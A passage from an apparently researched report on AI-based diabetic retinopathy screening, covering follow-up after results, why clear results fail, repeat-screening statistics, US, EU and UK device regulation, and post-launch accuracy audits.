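Telling patients why and where to go also helps. In interviews with 300 patients in an earlier Tanzanian programme, those who knew that retinopathy is treatable and where to find the referral hospital were more likely to attend. Cleland and colleagues included both points in the script that staff used in the trial. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a service in northern India that gave people a written report with referral advice and phoned them a month later to check whether they had gone.

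Referral works only if specialists have room for the patients. Before Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, put AI cameras into 20 of its clinics, its staff confirmed that specialists would accept the patients the software flagged (Bonavitacola, 2026, *AAO 2026*).

### Three ways a clear result can fail

A person who gets a negative result may have retinopathy that the software missed, a different disease that it was not designed to detect, or healthy eyes that develop disease before the next screening. Each case needs a different safeguard.

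**Missed retinopathy.** Software can miss urgent disease as well as mild cases. In Dominica, Kemp and colleagues found that the software cleared 12 people whom the human grader had judged to have vision-threatening disease. All 12 had suspected macular damage, and none had proliferative retinopathy.

The basic protection is a specific rescreening date printed on the result. A service can also have people read some of the images that the software clears. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, used 6,904 stored photographs to simulate a service in which doctors read only the images that the software flagged. For diabetic retinopathy, doctors read just 7–8% of the images. The software's cut-off was meant to catch 99% of cases, but the service's sensitivity was 88.4%, compared with 91.7% when doctors read everything. Doctors could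 not correct the software's misses because they did not see the images it cleared.

Park and colleagues suggest having a person review borderline negatives, the images that score just below the cut-off. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 500 of them with the disease, the software gives 8,680 clear results, and 64 of those are wrong. Suppose half of the 64 are among the 10% of clear results with the highest scores. Reading those 868 people's images would recover up to 32 cases, whereas reading 868 chosen at random would recover about 6. A random sample is still worth reading because it shows how often the software's clear results are wrong, but it finds few of the missed cases. Borderline cases can be reviewed only if the software reports a score, and some software reports only a category.

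**Diseases the software was not built to detect.** *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* describes a project in a São Paulo shelter where the specialist found no diabetic retinopathy in any readable eye. However, 70 of the 76 eyes had some abnormality, and 24 showed signs of possible glaucoma. A program that looked only for retinopathy could have cleared many of these eyes without making a mistake about retinopathy. In Pennsylvania, the graders saw no retinopathy in 1,916 of the 3,121 examinations that led to a referral. They recommended a visit because of other findings, such as suspected glaucoma, so the same program could have cleared all of these people.

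Seven of the 12 people whom the software wrongly cleared in Dominica also had a different macular disease, which it was not trained to detect. Retinal detachments are even harder to catch because they often start near the edge of the retina, outside the area a standard photograph covers. Rescreening with the same software does little to catch any of these diseases. Users need to be told plainly what the software did not check, and they should keep any appointments for ordinary eye examinations.

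Retinopathy can develop within six months of a correct clear result. Limiting the time between screenings reduces this risk, and people who become more likely to develop the disease, for example through pregnancy or worsening blood sugar control, may need an earlier check. If someone is diagnosed with retinopathy between screenings, graders who don't know the outcome should re-examine the earlier photograph. If they see disease there, the software missed it. If they don't, the disease was either new or not visible in the photograph.

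Where people rarely return for screening, referring them earlier protects them for longer. Dominica refers people with even mild retinopathy to the eye clinic because it has no robust system for recalling them each year. The clinic then registers them and can arrange regular reviews.

For all three problems, symptoms should override any screening result. Someone with new floaters, flashes of light, a shadow across their vision or sudden blurring needs same-day care, even if they had a clear result that morning.

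### Whether a second screening catches what the first missed

IDx-DR missed 12.8% of people with the disease in its trial. If a second screening had the same miss rate and its errors were independent of the first's, the two together would miss only about 1.6% (12.8% of 12.8%). The FDA judged false negatives acceptable partly because of repeat screening, although it did not claim that the errors were independent.

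Misses at successive screenings probably aren't independent. The same camera routine photographs the same central area, so a haemorrhage outside the frame will probably be outside it again next year. Macular swelling that leaves no fatty deposits looks normal in both pictures. A cataract may hide the same patch of retina, and if the training images contained few eyes like the patient's, the software will be no better at reading them the second time. IDx-DR's results barely changed when operators photographed the same people repeatedly. Software this consistent is likely to repeat its mistakes when staff rescreen someone soon afterwards.

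The effect depends on the correlation between the two errors, r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the software always repeats its first result. With a miss rate m, the share of people missed both times is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The right-hand column of the table assumes that only 60% of people come back for the second screening, close to the share of American adults with diabetes who get the recommended checks. Both columns assume that the disease doesn't change between screenings.

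| Correlation between errors | Still missed if everyone returns | Still missed if 60% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.8 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 12.8% | 12.8% |

Even with unrelated errors, poor attendance leaves nearly four times as many people undetected as the simple calculation suggests.

A better argument for repeat screening is that retinopathy tends to get worse, which makes it easier to see. IDx-DR flagged everyone in its trial whose retinopathy was beyond the mildest referable level. Someone it misses this year may therefore have more obvious damage at the next screening, usually while treatment can still help. Repeat screening helps when disease is slow and people return, but not when the software consistently misses a type of disease. The program Duggal and colleagues tested after retraining detected 26.5% of eyes with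 macular oedema. Two screenings would miss 54% of these eyes if the errors were unrelated, and 73.5% if the software made the same errors again.

A maker can measure the correlation using screening services' photographs of the same people from successive years. Researchers can pick people whom graders judged to have referable disease at both visits, run the software on both sets, and count how many of the people it missed the first time it also missed the second time. Having a human grader or a different program read the second set would probably reduce the correlation, because either is less likely to share the first program's weaknesses.

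### What each result should tell people

Chen and Chen point out that a same-day result may support follow-up only when people understand what a positive, negative or unreadable result means. The wording below is a starting point, and the maker should test whether people understand it. The maker fills in the dates, the clinic, and the miss rate from its own validation study.

| Result | Suggested wording |
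|---|---|
| Clear | "The software found no diabetic retinopathy that needs referral in these photographs. It misses about 13 in every 100 people who have the disease. It did not check for glaucoma, a detached retina or other eye problems. Have your next screening by [date]. If you notice new floaters, flashes, a shadow across your sight or sudden blurring, get eye care the same day, whatever this result says." |
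| Refer | "The software found signs of diabetic retinopathy. An eye specialist needs to examine you to find out whether you have it, and some people with this result do not. The disease can take your sight without warning, but treatment can stop it getting worse. Go to [clinic, address, phone number] by [date]. If your sight changes before then, go the same day." |
| Unreadable | "The software could not read your photographs, so you have no result. This is not an all-clear. A cataract or bleeding inside the eye can be the cause. Have new photographs taken with dilated pupils, or see an eye specialist, by [date]. If your sight has changed suddenly, go the same day." |

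The wording for a clear result avoids the phrase "your eyes are healthy" because no retinopathy test can support that claim. It gives the miss rate instead of a negative predictive value because the maker of an open page rarely knows how common the disease is among its users. The "refer" wording names the clinic and says that treatment works, the two points linked to attendance in the Tanzanian interviews. Any warnings that regulators require would be added to this text.

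The message people get when their photographs can't be read deserves as much care as the others. At the Mass General Brigham clinics, the software could give a result in 72% of about 4,000 examinations, and 18% were positive, so more people left without a result than with a referral.

### Urgent cases when no clinician is involved

A web page has no nurse to notice that a patient has lost sight in one eye and phone the hospital, so its maker has to plan for that patient in advance. If someone reports a sudden change in vision in the opening questions, the page should show where to get same-day care instead of an upload button. Screening them could do harm, because a clear result might persuade them to stay at home.

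Some people with urgent disease have no symptoms, so how soon they are seen depends on the software's output. IDx-DR gives the same "refer" result for moderate retinopathy and for fragile new vessels that could bleed at any time. If the page sets one deadline that is short enough for the worst cases, eye clinics will fill up with people who could have waited. In the example of 10,000 low-risk people, the software flags 1,320, of whom at most 50 have vision-threatening disease. A program that also grades severity could sort them, if its maker has validated its sensitivity for the severe grades. Otherwise a trained grader should look at every flagged image within a day or two and phone the people who need to be seen first. The grader would read only 13% of the images, so the software would still save most of the labour.

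Someone also has to notice when a referred patient doesn't turn up. Staff in a screening programme can check clinic records and call the patient, but the maker of an anonymous upload page can't know what share of the people it flagged ever saw a specialist. The maker could offer to send a reminder that asks whether the person went. This would recover some of the missing information, but the maker would have to collect and protect contact details.

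### When an imperfect test is better than none

Software that misses 13 of every 100 cases still helps people who would otherwise have no eye check, because without it all 100 would be missed. There is good evidence that software in ordinary clinics reaches such people. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* compared primary-care sites at Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American hospital group, that did and did not adopt autonomous screening. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients having the recommended yearly test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the sites that adopted it. Among Black patients, the share rose by 12.2 points at those sites and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The researchers weighted the data to make the patients comparable, but the software was not assigned to sites at random, and the pandemic disrupted care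 in the same period.

The argument for such a tool weakens when more of its users would have seen a specialist anyway. Suppose 100 people with referable disease use a tool that finds 87.2% of cases, and that 36% of the people it flags who would otherwise have gone unscreened go to a clinic. Suppose also that those who would have seen a specialist all go if flagged and all skip the visit after a clear result, and that the specialist would have missed nothing. If 20 of the 100 would have seen a specialist, the tool gets about 25 extra people to a clinic, and about 3 miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have received. If 90 would have seen one, about 3 extra people get to a clinic and about 12 miss a diagnosis. The two numbers are equal when about 71 would have seen a specialist.

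This calculation counts only retinopathy. People who skip a full eye examination also miss the check for glaucoma and other diseases, so the true break-even point is lower. The people the tool leaves worse off are different from those it helps, and they had adequate care before it.

A camera in a diabetes clinic or a rural health centre can bring screening to people who have never had it. In the trial by Wolf and colleagues, 35 of the 164 young people had never had a diabetic eye examination, and they were more likely than the others to be Black, Hispanic or from low-income families. An open upload page is less likely to reach such people, because users must already have a retinal photograph. Most people who have one got it from an optometrist, a hospital or a screening service, where a professional may already have looked at it.

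## Legal status for clinics and for consumers

Anyone with a retinal photograph can upload it to a web page that accepts such images, but whether the page's maker may lawfully check it for signs of disease depends mainly on the purpose for which the maker offers the software. The same program can be an unregulated research tool, a prescription device or an illegal product.

### What makes software a medical device

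Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's guidance on programs that advise clinicians, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), counts software that searches a person's retina for haemorrhages as a device, but not software that analyses the retina to let the person into a secure building.

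Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its labels, advertising, design and distribution, and from statements by the company's representatives, so a maker can't settle the matter just by declaring a purpose.

A "research only" notice is therefore one piece of evidence among several. The notice is accurate if a university group shares a program so that other researchers can run it on stored, anonymous images. But if the group opens a page that invites people with diabetes to upload photographs and tells them whether to see a specialist, the page is screening them, and the FDA would have good grounds to treat it as a medical device.

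US law allows experiments with medical devices under 21 CFR part 812. A study of a diagnostic device is exempt from most of those rules only if, among other conditions, an established test confirms the diagnosis. A study in which volunteers upload photographs and then all have a dilated eye examination could meet that condition, but a public web page with no examination could not.

A "not medical advice" notice has a similar problem. The FDA considered the phrase "talk to your doctor" in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency's view is that adding the phrase to an output that directs the user towards an action does not make the output less directive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, accepts this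 point in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), though it disputes other parts of the paper. The FDA was discussing how risky a device is, not whether a product is a device, but the same reasoning probably applies to both.

Notices can still narrow a device's intended use. A maker may say that its software does not check for glaucoma, and the FDA requires this kind of warning for retinal software.

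The test gives a less certain answer for general-purpose chatbots. Their makers don't market them for detecting retinopathy, so a user who asks one to read a retinal photograph chooses the medical purpose. That changes if the chatbot's maker advertises the ability, or if another company puts the model behind a page called "Check your eyes for diabetic damage". That company would then be offering a device and would have to test the finished product itself, because the FDA looks at the device, not the underlying model, as the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

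### The US rule for retinal screening software

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. Retinal screening software is in class II under 21 CFR 886.1100, which the FDA wrote after authorising IDx-DR. The regulation, reproduced in the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, covers prescription software that evaluates images of the eye to screen for retinal diseases. It isn't limited to diabetic retinopathy, although the four products described earlier all screen for that disease.

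Class II devices must meet "special controls", requirements specific to each type of device. The maker of retinal software must give the FDA a full technical description of the algorithm, minimum camera specifications and a plan for handling security flaws. It must also explain how it limits harm from operator mistakes and incorrect patient reports.

The clinical data must include sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, for every condition the software reports. EyeArt reports both mtmDR and vision-threatening disease, so it needs separate figures for each. The maker must test the software "under anticipated conditions of use" and measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras. A laboratory test on stored images is therefore not enough for a new product.

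The maker also has to provide a training programme for the people taking the photographs, and to test whether the training works. It must define in advance what size of technical change could affect safety or effectiveness.

The label has to describe the patients and clinics in the trial and explain how to take a good photograph. It must also warn that:

- the software must not be used to screen for other diseases;
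- its result is only a screening diagnosis, so it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care;
- it does not treat the disease.

To sell a new product, a company usually shows the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and the FDA clears the product if it agrees. For example, iHealthScreen compared iPredict-DR with IDx-DR, which has the same intended use, patients and type of user and differs mainly in the camera. Under 21 CFR 807.97, it is misleading for a company to present clearance as official FDA approval. An upload page with an "FDA approved" banner would break that rule even if its software had been cleared for clinics.

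### The cleared products

| Product | First allowed | Cameras | Who may use it | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (LumineticsCore) | 2018 | Topcon NW400 | Healthcare providers | Adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy |
| EyeArt | 2020 | Canon CR-2 AF, Canon CR-2 Plus AF, Topcon NW400 | Healthcare providers | Adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of mtmDR |
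| AEYE-DS | 2022 | Topcon NW400, Optomed Aurora | Healthcare providers | Adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy |
| iPredict-DR | 2026 | iCare DRSPlus | Healthcare providers | Adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy |

All four are prescription devices. The FDA document for iPredict-DR describes the user as a clinician or healthcare assistant in a primary-care or diabetes clinic, with at most half an hour of self-training.

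Screening software delivered over the web can be cleared. Clinic staff using iPredict-DR, for example, upload photographs through a web page, and the company's server returns a report. An upload page open to the public could look almost the same to a visitor, but the two differ legally in who uses them, which camera took the photograph and whether the patient belongs to the group the company tested.

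### Software for use at home

No retinal classifier appears to have FDA authorisation for sale directly to consumers. Clearance under 21 CFR 886.1100 cannot provide it, because the regulation covers only prescription devices.

The nearest comparison is a home scanner, Notal Vision's Scanly Home OCT, which the FDA authorised in 2024 and regulates under 21 CFR 886.1600. Patients scan their own eyes, and software outlines and measures pockets of fluid in the retina. A doctor prescribes the scanner to patients already diagnosed with wet age-related macular degeneration, in which leaking vessels damage the macula, and reviews the results. Patients use it between clinic visits, which it does not replace, and doctors are not meant to base treatment decisions on its measurements alone.

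The authorisation shows that the FDA will accept images patients take of their own eyes, but it offers much less support for an open upload page. The scanner's maker supplies the hardware and knows which disease the patient has, and an eye doctor is already responsible for the patient's care. A person who uploads a photograph to a public page may have none of these protections, and might act on an all-clear without speaking to anyone.

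### Why the decision-support exemption does not apply

In 2016 Congress took some software that helps clinicians make decisions out of the definition of a device. To qualify, a program must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
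- It supports or makes recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis of the recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

A retinal classifier fails the first condition because it analyses images. This holds even for a phone snapshot of a retina, because the FDA guidance treats a picture taken for non-medical reasons as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

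Software can still be a device if it reports several possible diagnoses instead of one. The guidance's list of devices includes software that ranks possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image. A chatbot that answered "this could be diabetic retinopathy, a blocked vein or high blood pressure" would be doing much the same, if its maker intended it for that purpose.

The January 2026 guidance is more lenient than the previous version, but not towards software that analyses images. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's presentation on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), illustrates the limit with radiology software. Such software may summarise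 a radiologist's written findings and suggest a diagnosis for the clinician to review, but if it also analyses the scan to produce the findings, the FDA will oversee it as a device. By analogy, device rules would apply to a program that reads a retinal photograph, but might not apply to one that reads an eye doctor's report and suggests a date for the next visit.

Tools for patients fail the third condition, because the exemption covers only advice to healthcare professionals. Most patients can't check a recommendation against medical training and the patient's history, as a professional can. The FDA says it wants more decision support for patients and will apply its existing policies to these tools. Under some of those policies, the agency doesn't enforce its requirements for low-risk software, but the policies don't change the legal definition of a medical device.

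The guidance is not binding, and a company may propose another way of meeting the law. The ban on image analysis and the limit to healthcare professionals are binding, because Congress wrote both into the statute.

### What the general-wellness policy allows

Under its separate policy on general wellness products, also revised in January 2026, the FDA does not enforce device rules against low-risk products offered only for general health. A maker may say that healthy habits help people reduce their risk of a chronic disease or live well with one, if the link is well established.

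The glucose-sensor company Dexcom relied on a distinction of this kind in 2024, when it added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors. The feature gives wellness recommendations based on the user's readings. Dexcom said the feature needed no FDA submission, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

A web page could probably remind people with diabetes to book a yearly eye examination without becoming a regulated device. It could also store and display their photographs, since US law does not count software that only does that as a device. Once it reports signs of retinopathy, it is detecting a disease, which falls outside the wellness policy. Renaming the output a "retinal wellness score" would probably not help, especially if the page advised people with low scores to see an eye specialist.

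### What the August 2026 discussion paper proposes

The FDA's discussion paper concerns generative AI, meaning models that produce free text or other open-ended content. It does not directly affect IDx-DR and its competitors, because they return one of a few fixed results. It matters for chatbots and web pages built on them.

The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting by itself. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics, advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high.

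The FDA does not place retinal screening on these scales. But telling someone to see a specialist directs an action, and a person with proliferative retinopathy who is wrongly given the all-clear could lose their sight. A chatbot used for screening would therefore rank fairly high on both scales.

The FDA is considering whether software for patients carries greater risk than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also raises the problem of conversations that become more directive as they go on. For example, a chatbot might begin by explaining what a microaneurysm is and end by telling the user to skip this year's eye examination.

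The FDA would assess a chatbot for both missed cases and unnecessary referrals. A chatbot that sent every user to a specialist would miss nobody, but the agency would count the unnecessary referrals as harm.

The paper outlines two stages of testing. First, the maker would run the finished product, set up as it will be for users, on a large set of benchmark questions to check whether it recognises urgent cases, stays within its purpose, indicates uncertainty and gives consistent answers when the wording changes. The maker would then confirm the results with real or realistic patients, using methods that range from running the software on past cases to a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence.

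The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for future applications. It also states that the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The paper does not settle which uses of generative AI make a product a device. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, and points out that the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only years later.

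Companies can seek clearance without waiting for a new policy. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025, which uses a language model to talk to patients while treatment decisions follow a fixed medical protocol under a clinician's supervision. The FDA is also running a pilot, TEMPO, that exempts some digital health products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect real-world data. One participant offers therapy by phone through an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. The exemption is limited and gives companies outside the pilot no right to launch.

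### Comments for and against

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a news item from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging software by both its independence and its consequences, but opposes treating it as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It argues that the assessment should depend on how the output leads to a medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews it first.

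The Chamber's argument is reasonable, but it doesn't support an open upload page, where no qualified person checks a false all-clear before the user decides to stay at home. It would better support a page that sent every photograph and result to the user's own doctor.

The Chamber also wants clearer criteria with worked examples, because small differences in how companies describe their products could otherwise lead to very different requirements. It prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency". Retinal screening suits this approach because researchers already know how to measure sensitivity and specificity for a single task.

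Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want makers, not clinicians, to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate the devices. The case is stronger for a consumer page, because no clinician is involved who could share the responsibility.

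The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy paid to guide companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a trial tests only one version of a product at one moment, that the cost of a trial can bankrupt a company before its first sale, and that monitoring finds failures nobody predicted.

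The argument for replacing part of a trial with monitoring is weaker for retinal screening than for many other uses. People who are wrongly cleared usually have no symptoms and no reason to complain, so the maker of a web page with anonymous users might never learn of the error. Monitoring could do this only if the maker arranged for specialists to re-examine people the software had cleared.

### The European Union

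EU law also starts from the maker's intended purpose, which the Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, defines by the label, instructions, advertising and the maker's clinical evaluation. A "research only" notice therefore has to agree with the rest of the maker's material.

Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa, or in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, or in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A retinal classifier is therefore at least class IIa. A good argument for a higher class is that missed proliferative disease can lead to permanent blindness, though the maker can answer that repeat screening gives another chance to find it.

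Makers of devices in class IIa or higher need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments appoint to assess devices. Some software still on sale has a certificate issued under the older EU directive. Such a certificate can remain valid until the end of 2028 if the maker meets the conditions and makes no significant change to the design. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including the rules for classifying software, so makers should check the current text before applying.

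The EU has no equivalent of the American prescription-only regulation for retinal software; each member state decides which devices need a prescription. A maker could in principle apply for a certificate covering use by the public, but the device would have to meet extra requirements. Its design must account for laypeople's skills and surroundings and reduce the risk that they misread the result. Where appropriate, the device must also warn them when it has failed to give a valid result, so a retinal screening page would need to show a clear message when a photograph is unreadable.

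The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, as retinal classifiers do. The maker must then manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

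Human oversight could be the hardest duty to meet for a website that lets anyone upload a retinal photograph. The Act does not require a doctor to read every image, but a company that leaves users to interpret the result alone would have to explain who can notice that the software is failing and stop it.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on directives the EU has since replaced. Under these rules, software that allows direct diagnosis is generally in class IIa, and much other software is in class I, which makers can certify themselves. A program that decides without a clinician whether a patient needs referral probably belongs in class IIa, because its output determines the decision. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, has been planning for several years to move more software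 into higher classes.

A maker can also sell in Great Britain with an EU certificate. Certificates issued under the current EU regulation are valid there until 30 June 2030, and the UK government has proposed accepting them indefinitely. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. A company based outside the UK needs a UK representative and must register its product with the MHRA.

Under MHRA guidance in the UK, a general statement that a product is not a medical device does not help if its label or advertising makes or implies medical claims.

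The decision to use a product in a national screening programme is separate from permission to sell it. The UK National Screening Committee advises on that decision, which depends on evidence that the software works among the people the programme screens.

### From a clinic file to a consumer file

A US maker whose software is already cleared for clinics can't open it to consumers just by changing "healthcare providers" to "anyone" in its paperwork. The table lists what the law now requires and what a consumer application would probably need. The right-hand column is inference, because the FDA has published no checklist for this kind of product.

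| Subject | Law | Inference for direct consumer use |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | 21 CFR 886.1100 covers only prescription software | The maker needs a new classification, probably through the De Novo route |
| Instructions | Under 21 CFR 801.5, a layperson must be able to use the device safely from its directions; prescription devices are exempt | Tests show that suitable people understand the page and unsuitable people stop |
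| Accuracy | Clinical data must reflect the anticipated conditions of use | People upload their own photographs at home, then have a dilated examination |
| Cameras | The maker must state minimum specifications and measure variation between cameras | The page accepts only listed cameras and refuses files it cannot trace |
| Operators | The maker must provide training and test its effect | The public can follow the training alone, or the image check replaces the trained operator |
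| Follow-up | The label must warn that advising follow-up care is critical | The page gives a specific clinic and date, and someone checks whether the person went |

The De Novo route is for new types of devices whose risks the FDA can control without the strict approval process for class III. The FDA authorized IDx-DR through this route in 2018. If the FDA decided that special controls could not make an unsupervised retinal test safe, the test would stay in class III and need that approval.

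The requirement on instructions may be the hardest to meet. US law exempts prescription devices from including directions for laypeople because these devices are not safe to use without a practitioner's supervision. The makers of the four cleared products accepted prescription status. Anyone applying to sell the same kind of software to consumers would have to argue that it is safe without supervision, and support that with evidence from people who used it without help.

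Testing more cameras requires a larger trial. If a company wanted to accept images from ten cameras and repeated the earlier example trial of 176 cases for each one, it would need 1,760 people with the disease, which means recruiting about 35,200 people at 5% prevalence. The FDA accepted far smaller trials for AEYE-DS's handheld camera in clinics, so the company would probably not need that many. But it could not claim to have tested every camera whose pictures could be uploaded to an open web page.

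A maker could avoid some of these problems by keeping the product on prescription. A clinician would confirm that the person has diabetes but no symptoms or earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, then order the test online and receive the result. The person could still take part from home, as patients with the Scanly scanner do. The maker would need new evidence for images uploaded at home and a new submission to the FDA, but it would not have to show that people can safely screen themselves without a clinician.

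## Checking accuracy after launch

Once a product is on sale, its software, cameras and mix of patients can change, and its accuracy can drift from the figures in its pivotal trial.

### Why accuracy can change

A new camera can change the results even if the software stays the same. For EyeArt's 2023 update, Eyenuk photographed the same people with two makes of camera. The software wrongly flagged 34 of 250 eyes without mtmDR in the Canon images and 22 of 248 in the Topcon images (FDA clearance summary, 2023). A clinic that replaced its Canon with a Topcon might therefore see about a third fewer false alarms.

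A different mix of patients can have a larger effect. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a program on American-style screening images and found that its sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 54% among White patients, 66% among Latin American patients and 79% among Indian patients. If a clinic's cases changed from all Latin American patients to half Latin American and half White, sensitivity would fall from 66% to about 60%. The program was a research model with lower sensitivity than any cleared product, so the gaps may be smaller in commercial software.

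The software can also change. Its maker may release an update, or a web page may rely on another company's model, which that company can replace without notice.

Locking a program prevents only changes to the software. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* mentions no known monitoring protocol for IDx-DR and links this to the program being locked. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that the usual tests on stored data are not designed to predict how a device behaves as clinics change. It asks companies and hospitals what should trigger a closer look, but it is not guidance and sets no rules.

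### What a service can monitor without knowing the truth

A server can record the share of images it rejects, the share of people it flags and the distribution of its scores without an expert having to read any images. Staff should break these figures down by clinic, camera and operator, because a national average can hide a problem at one clinic, such as a dirty lens.

A change in the rejection rate often has a cause other than a software fault. In India, Google's program rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people, so the rate would rise if more of the patients were over 60.

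The share of people flagged is a poor measure of how much disease the software misses. If 5% of patients have mtmDR, software with IDx-DR's accuracy flags 13.2% of all patients. If its sensitivity fell from 87% to 60%, the share would drop only to 11.8%, because most of the people flagged do not have mtmDR. A service would need about 4,700 screenings for an 80% chance of detecting this drop, and a small rise in prevalence could cancel it out.

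Changes in scores can reveal a problem sooner than changes in results. If a new camera raises everyone's score slightly, the whole distribution moves, but only people near the cut-off get a different result. This check requires software that reports a score.

Koch and colleagues compared the images themselves. Their most successful method trains a second classifier to tell recent images from those in the original collection. If it does this better than chance on images it has not seen, the two groups differ. With 500 training images from each group and 500 test images, the method detected every simulated change in image quality or in the presence of other illnesses. A change in the mix of male and female patients was much harder to detect, and the method's detection rate was only 79% even with 30,000 training images.

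Such an alarm does not show whether accuracy has fallen. In the same study, the program's sensitivity was 82% among people with other illnesses and 58% among people without them, although it made more grading errors in the group with other illnesses. An influx of patients with other illnesses would therefore set off the alarm even though the program was catching a larger share of referable disease.

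A service can check for unannounced changes in the model by resubmitting the same stored images every day. A locked classifier should always return the same results. If a new version changed the results for 1% of images, a set of 300 typical images would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Images that score close to the cut-off are especially useful because their results change first. A chatbot's answers vary even when the model stays the same, so this check would need several runs per image to distinguish a new model from the usual variation.

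### Auditing clear results

Measuring sensitivity or NPV requires new expert readings. A basic audit looks for disease among the people whom the software cleared:

1. List everyone who got a clear result during a fixed period, such as three months.
2. Have a computer choose people from the list at random, so that staff cannot pick easy cases.
3. Mix their photographs with some from people the software flagged, and hide the software's results from the readers.
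4. Have two experts grade both eyes, with a third to settle disagreements. Where possible, offer the people a dilated examination and an OCT scan as well.
5. Divide the number of people with missed disease by the number audited, calculate the confidence limit, and compare the result with a stopping rule set before the audit.

Suppose the experts read 300 clear results and find no missed disease. If 1% of all clear results were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The upper 95% limit on the share of clear results that are wrong is therefore about 1%, so the NPV is probably at least 99%. For any audit that finds no missed disease, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people audited.

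The service has to choose its own stopping rate. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a Danish study, mentions no universally accepted threshold for sensitivity or specificity. The service could start from the lowest sensitivity it would accept. If that is 75%, the minimum in IDx-DR's trial, and 5% of patients have mtmDR, about 1.4% of clear results would be wrong. At IDx-DR's measured sensitivity, 0.7% would be wrong.

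An audit of 300 people cannot reliably separate those two rates, because it would find about four missed cases with an inadequate program and two with a sound one. If the service stopped the software at five misses, it would stop the inadequate program only 43% of the time and the sound one 7% of the time. With 1,500 people and a limit of 17 misses, those figures would be 86% and 6%. A service could reach 1,500 people over five quarterly audits, but a faulty program could then run for more than a year. A single missed case of proliferative retinopathy that is plainly visible in the photograph should therefore trigger an immediate investigation, whatever the total number of misses.

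### Why a clean audit says little about sensitivity

The 1% limit is a share of clear results, not of people with the disease. When the disease is rare, 1% of clear results can be more people than the software has found to have it. The table assumes that 10,000 people were screened and that an audit of 300 clear results found no missed disease.

| Cases found by the software | Clear results | Cases missed if 1% of clear results are wrong | Lowest likely sensitivity |
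|---|---|---|---|
| 436 | 8,680 | 87 | 83% |
| 87 | 8,990 | 90 | 49% |
| 17 | 9,050 | 91 | 16% |

If 1% of users have the disease and the software misses half of them, an audit of 300 clear results would have about a one in five chance of including no missed cases.

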